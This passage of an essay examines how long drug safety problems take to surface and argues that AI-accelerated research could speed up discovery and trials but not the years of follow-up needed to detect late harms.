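The gradual path also needs adjusting for late harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if a disaster is going to happen, it can strike at any time, at a constant rate, so each year without one lowers the probability that one is coming. If that probability starts at 10% and the rate is 0.2 per year, five years without a disaster reduce it to about 4%. But if the harm cannot begin before year ten, the probability is still 10% after five years, and the absence of harm so far is no reason to speed up.

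Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and mention side effects that become visible only with time. In their model, a company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that a cap on how fast the company can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives society the best worst-case guarantee. This is close to a staged release. The regulator still has to set the cap by weighing likely benefits against possible harms, so a promising treatment for a deadly disease could have a very high cap.

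### How long safety problems take to surface after approval

Regulators often discover serious problems several years after they approve a medicine. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, the agency had taken new safety action on 71 of them, or 32%. The 123 actions were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years, and for the middle half of the affected medicines it was between 2.5 and 6 years.

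In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period. Of 560 medicines approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 (23%) had faced a safety-related action by the end of 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether a 2007 law that gave the FDA more power over safety had made a difference. Among medicines that faced action within five years of approval, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. These medians leave out every action after the fifth year, so they are not comparable with the 4.2 years. Over the whole follow-up, they found no statistically significant change in timing.

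Cancer drugs often gain new warnings years after approval. Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues examined 37 drugs that had been on sale for at least ten years in *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025). Thirty gained a new serious warning five or more years after approval, and nine gained one after more than ten years. Only two gained a new boxed warning that late.

None of these delays measures latency, because each is counted from when the regulator approved the medicine, not from when the harmed patient first took it. A drug that went on sale in 2001 may injure someone in 2008 within a week of that person's first dose. Doctors may have begun giving it to new kinds of patients or combining it with other drugs. Stefanovski and colleagues think that wider and longer use both help to explain the late warnings.

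Slow detection accounts for some of the delay. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined medicines that at least one country had withdrawn. For those launched after 1960, the median time was 4 years from launch to the first published report of the harm, and 3 years from that report to the first withdrawal. Part of the first delay probably also came after someone had noticed the harm, because doctors often fail to report the reactions they see.

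The number of patients also affects how long it takes to detect harms. Among recent approvals in Doernberg and colleagues' study, medicines for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other medicines to face their first safety action (uncertainty range 2.4 to 28 times). According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, the researchers think this reflects how hard it is to detect harms when few people take a drug. More patients and better reporting could shorten that part of the delay.

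An early group may need a lead of more than four or five years, because the 4.2-year median covers only problems that regulators had already found. No medicine in Downing and colleagues' study had been on sale for much more than 16 years, so the study could not have included a harm that takes 20 years to appear.

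## Claims that AI-run research could compress medical timelines

Several leaders of AI companies expect AI to do many decades of medical research within a few years. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. Dattani and Trefethen set out to test that prediction in the podcast episode *Will AI solve medicine?* If he is right, doctors could soon offer patients many new treatments, none with a long record of use. Whether AI could also shorten the wait for that record depends on which parts of medical research are limited mainly by thinking rather than by time.

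### The case for a compressed century

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. In it, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, directing lab robots or human staff, and inventing new ways to measure things. He predicts that they would produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

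Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He argues that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them all at once.

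Amodei does set a limit, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't work out by reasoning. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, although he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. A thousand years in ten is the same average speed as a hundred in one, so his doubt concerns the fixed delay at the start, not the speed AI could reach afterwards.

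Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge trials to show it is worth taking. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He expects drugs that work very well to take about a year from start to finish, with many drugs going through at once and a few attempts at each. Three one-year attempts would fit easily into a decade, and he thinks that by the end of that decade cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more and the human lifespan could double to about 150 years.

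MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a similar speed-up for technology as a whole, which they call "a century in a decade". Because research has diminishing returns, they estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade to produce ten times the progress. Even their conservative forecast is growth of about ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

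MacAskill and Moorhouse claim much less about medicine than Amodei does. They accept that drug trials in people are hard to speed up. They argue that even if medicine made no progress, the world could see a century's worth overall, because fields such as mathematics and computer science would advance so quickly.

### The one-year trial

The best-known criticism of Amodei's view of trials, by Teslo, begins with a misquotation. Teslo quotes Amodei as speculating, in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that trials might take one year. According to the transcript, Patel said this. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he asks Amodei to suppose that "it takes a year for the clinical trials to work out". Amodei had said only that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". The criticism still applies to something Amodei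 wrote, because his 2024 essay estimates about a year per drug.

Teslo argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed, and AI may well raise that share. But even when a drug is almost certain to work, researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

Amodei has a partial answer, because trials of very effective drugs need fewer patients. If the standard treatment cures 30% of patients and a new one cures 35%, a trial needs about 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the new one cures 80%, about 20 in each group are enough. Dattani and Trefethen describe how researchers stopped an early trial of the HIV drug AZT when 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on the drug. They also note that the FDA authorised the cancer drug Gleevec before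 researchers had reported results from its final large trial.

Smaller trials save recruitment time, and a large effect lets researchers stop as soon as the difference is clear, but neither helps if the outcome takes years to occur in anyone. If a drug cures an infection in three months, a trial can show this in little more than three months. Showing that a drug prevents dementia in healthy 50-year-olds would take years, however well it works, because few of them would develop dementia in the next few years even without the drug.

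Small trials also provide very little information about harm. If none of 20 treated patients has a serious side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 14%. Trefethen, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests testing safety by giving the drug to thousands of people but keeping them in the trial only briefly. This is a sensible way to detect harms that appear early, but it would provide no information about later years.

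### Which stages AI can shorten

The time from an idea to a long safety record has several parts, and AI would affect them very differently.

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Choosing targets, designing drugs, planning experiments | Growing cells and observing animals |
| Recruitment | Finding suitable patients and hospitals | Getting people to take part and treating them |
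| Analysis | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Approval | Writing and checking applications | Settling doubts about the evidence |
| Follow-up | Noticing a harm once it has begun | The years before it begins |

Approval and the trials that lead up to it offer the most room for improvement. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. He wants regulators to decide now what would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some tests, such as those used to choose doses or predict toxicity. He also suggests *synthetic control arms*, in which researchers compare treated patients with existing data instead of recruiting an untreated group. Trials could then need thousands fewer volunteers. The existing data could show how often a late harm occurs without the drug, but researchers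 would still have to wait to see what happens to the people who took it.

Much of the possible time saving doesn't depend on AI. COVID-19 vaccine makers overlapped trial phases that companies normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed the results as they came in. Dattani and Trefethen point out that these trials finished within a year with 30,000 or more participants each. They also praise Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested about a dozen COVID-19 treatments against a shared control group in two years. In Australia, researchers can start most early trials once an ethics committee approves them, and only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that patients there start treatment about twice as quickly as in the United States.

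Trefethen is most doubtful that AI could shorten follow-up. He worries most about preventive drugs that healthy people take every day for years, because a drug might build up in the body and healthy people will want stronger evidence of safety. His example is a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease but causes bleeding in the brain, sometimes only after two years. He struggles to see how AI could remove the "need for multi-year safety data in real humans". He is not certain, though, and mentions that someone he respects told him he was being far too conservative.

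AI could help detect some slow harms earlier. Dattani notes that organs such as the lungs have a lot of spare capacity, so a drug could damage them for years before a patient noticed anything. If the damage begins in the first month, software that recognises slight changes in scans or blood tests might find it in the first year. But neither this software nor any other test could find a tumour that has not yet formed.

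Faster trials also leave less time for late harms to appear before a drug goes on sale. When trials take seven years, the first volunteers may be several years past their first dose by then. They are few, and many took the drug only briefly, but a harm that typically appears in year three could show up among them. If the whole process takes one year, no volunteer has been followed for more than a year when general use begins. Regulators could restore the early users' lead over the general public by releasing the drug in stages, but they would have to plan for it, whereas slow trials provide some of that lead without planning.

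*AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, predicts that drug companies will push for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for approval without a traditional trial of whether the drug works. That may be reasonable for a drug with a large and obvious benefit, but the first patients to take it would still face more uncertainty about harm.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation is of limited use if the rest runs at the old speed. The same arithmetic applies to any job with stages that follow one another. If p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

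overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A treatment might need ten years of discovery, testing and approval, then 15 years of follow-up to settle a question about late harm, for a total of 25 years. AI can speed up the first ten, so p is 0.4. If that work becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to 16 years, a 1.6-fold gain. If it takes no time at all, the total is still 15 years, a 1.7-fold gain.

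| Follow-up needed | Original total | Gain if other work is ten times as fast | Gain if other work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.25 years | 8.2 times | 41 times |
| 1 year | 11 years | 5.5 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | 15 years | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 15 years | 25 years | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 30 years | 40 years | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

If AI became a thousand times more capable, a result would move from the third column towards the fourth, which makes a large difference in the top row and hardly any in the bottom one. An overall tenfold speedup, like the one Amodei predicts for biology, is possible only if the part that AI can't speed up takes less than a tenth of the original time.

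The table shows how long it takes to learn a treatment's effects, not how long patients wait to receive it. Patients can receive a treatment before follow-up finishes, so a drug that once took ten years to reach them might take one, even if nobody can answer the 15-year question until year 16. Amodei's prediction is mainly about inventing treatments and getting them to patients, and Amdahl's law does little to undermine that part of it.

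If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, work could pile up at the later ones. Amodei expects this in medicine, and told Patel that AI would discover drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up". Companies might then concentrate on illnesses in which results come quickly. The FDA usually accepts early measurements as proof of benefit for blood cancers, but does so only about half the time for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. By the study's estimate, getting a new therapy to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI speeds up everything except the wait for results, diseases in which results come slowly could receive a smaller share of research than they do now.

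### What a thousand candidates at once can replace

Testing candidates in parallel can save decades compared with testing them one after another. Suppose each candidate for a new preventive treatment has a 1 in 10 chance of proving safe over 15 years. Researchers who tested them one at a time would need ten rounds on average, or 150 years. If they tested 50 at once, they would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one safe treatment in a single round. That round would still take 15 years, however many candidates they tested.

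Rounds in which researchers use one result to design the next candidate are harder to replace with parallel testing. A treatment might have three late harms, each of which designers can remove by choosing the right one of ten options. The second harm becomes visible only in patients who escape the first, and the third only in those who escape the second. Working in sequence, researchers would test ten candidates in each 15-year round and finish after three rounds, or 45 years. Testing every combination at once would take a single 15-year round but require 1,000 candidates (10 × 10 × 10).

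So a thousand candidates can replace three rounds, but with 1,000 volunteers for each candidate, the trial would need a million people. Removing six harms instead of three would require a million candidates and a billion people.

Testing every combination also works only if the right options are on the list at the start. Researchers often learn something unforeseen from a late harm. With natalizumab, for example, they could measure which patients faced the highest risk of brain infection only after enough patients had developed it. Researchers can use such lessons only in the next round, because the candidates in the current one have already been designed.

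AI could reduce the number of rounds by designing better candidates and learning more from each result, as Amodei suggests. He also hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will mean fewer attempts in people. Three rounds take nine months if each result arrives in three months, but if each result takes 15 years, a design that needs just one correction takes 30 years.

### Takeoff in years, latency in decades

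Forecasts of AI progress now involve periods much shorter than the time many harms take to appear. In a *fast takeoff*, AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in its second-quarter update for 2026 that its timelines had shortened slightly. Amodei told Patel he was about 90% sure that AI of the kind he describes would exist within ten years. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three.

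Suppose his hunch is right, and AI invents a treatment so quickly that the first patients receive it in January 2028. The table shows when a harm would appear if it took as long as some known harms did.

| Known example | Delay | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel obstruction after the RotaShield vaccine | Highest risk after 3 to 7 days | January 2028 |
| Leukaemia after the atomic bombs | First excess deaths after about 2 years | 2030 |
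| Solid cancers after the atomic bombs | First excess deaths after about 10 years | 2038 |
| Variant CJD | About 12 years on average | 2040 |
| Breast cancer in women who took DES | More than 20 years | After 2048 |
| Mesothelioma after asbestos exposure | Median of 32 years | 2060 |

If Amodei's period of 5 to 10 years also began in January 2028, it would end between 2033 and 2038. Researchers would probably detect a harm like the leukaemia in that time. A harm like the solid cancers might only just be starting to appear, and researchers would be unlikely to know about the slower harms.

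Rapid progress could make late harms less serious even if it didn't reveal them sooner. If AI eliminates most cancer by 2038, a treatment from 2028 that causes cancer in 2040 will do much less damage than it would today. This is probably the best reason for an optimist to accept a short safety record, since lives saved now are weighed against both the probability and the size of a later harm. But better medicine may not help with every kind of harm. Amodei himself thinks that existing Alzheimer's damage may be very difficult to reverse, and a treatment that slowly destroyed brain cells could do similar damage.

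Rapid progress could also prevent long-term records from building up. If a century of progress took a decade, 150 years' worth of new technology would arrive during a 15-year study. Most patients would probably switch to something better long before the study ended. Researchers could keep following people who had stopped, to learn about one-off treatments and lasting damage. But they might never find out what 15 years of continuous use does, because hardly anyone would have continued that long.

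Old drugs are an exception because their long records already exist. Trefethen is especially hopeful that AI will find new uses for them, since manufacturers already know how to make many of them cheaply. In the 1990s, researchers testing xanomeline against Alzheimer's disease noticed that it reduced hallucinations, but regulators approved a combination containing it for schizophrenia only decades later. AI that reads old trial reports might find such uses much sooner.

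### What people could know within ten years

For example, researchers could learn a lot about a treatment for ageing within Amodei's period. About 5% of 80-year-olds die each year. In a trial with 2,000 of them in each group, researchers would expect about 100 deaths in the first year without treatment, and about 50 with a treatment that halved the death rate. Chance would typically produce a difference of only about 12, so one year would be enough to show such a large and valuable benefit.

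That result would not show that people could live to 150. An 80-year-old would have to stay well for another 70 years to confirm it, and the treatment might stop working or start to cause harm at any time. In a footnote, Amodei grants that people might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not yet know it. He therefore wants reliable markers of ageing, which would have the same validation problem as today's ageing clocks. Experiments on primates wouldn't be quick either. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) that there will be no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan.

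Amodei's prediction of fast cures is therefore plausible for treatments with large, early benefits, including those for diseases that nobody can treat today. If millions of people took such a treatment, its rare early harms would soon become apparent. But a treatment invented in 2028 could not have a 15-year safety record by 2038. Amodei doesn't claim otherwise, and he acknowledges that studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades.

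### If prediction became nearly certain

One reply to Teslo is that sufficiently good AI would make long trials unnecessary. A reader responding on the website of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's article, imagines AI that tests treatments on very accurate simulations or lab-grown organs, 100 times as fast as in trials, and can be 99% certain that the results will carry over to people. The reader argues that if every patient with a chronic disease then became perfectly healthy on every measure within a few months, doctors probably wouldn't need 15 years of studies to judge the treatment effective and safe.

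This argument is persuasive for effectiveness, because doctors can see that a patient has recovered even if nobody knows how long the recovery will last. But good health after a few months is much weaker evidence of long-term safety. A girl whose mother had taken DES could have been healthy at age five on every measure her doctor knew of. The argument about safety therefore depends on the AI's predictions rather than the patients' recovery.

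Short observations are sometimes enough to predict the distant future. Physicists did not have to wait 30 years to learn that half of a sample of caesium-137 remains after about that long, because radioactive decay follows a simple law that they have tested on many substances. An equally well-tested model of the whole body could justify confidence in year one about what a drug would do in year 15. Doctors might then need only a year of observations before treating almost everyone.

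Researchers could test such a model without another wait. They could give it only what scientists knew about old drugs when those drugs first went on sale, and have it predict which ones would cause late harm. If it classified 300 drugs without a mistake, the rule of three would put its error rate below about 1% for drugs of that sort. The developers would have to keep the answers out of its training data, which would be difficult, since any medical library contains the history of DES. Success with 300 familiar drugs would also be weaker evidence about a treatment that worked in an entirely new way.

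The training data may be the larger obstacle. Transformer points out that scientists can write down equations for the atmosphere but not for the body, and that measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at only one moment. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that a shortage of data increasingly limits biological models more than their design does. Developers have partly addressed the shortage by training models on protein structures predicted by other AI systems. This helped expand some training sets from hundreds of thousands of entries to tens of millions. The same approach would be risky for late harms, because any gaps in the old model would carry over to the new one.

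MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful. They expect AI researchers to get far more out of existing data and to replace physical experiments with simulations in some fields, including the study of how drugs move through the body. AI has solved enough famous problems in mathematics and biology that it would be rash to rule this out for late harms. But if AI invented treatments very quickly, even 99% certainty about each one would not make follow-up unnecessary. If each new treatment had a 1% chance of a serious late harm that AI had missed, the chance that at least one had such a harm would be 18% with 20 treatments and 87% with 200. Researchers would still have to follow patients for years to find out which treatments were harmful.
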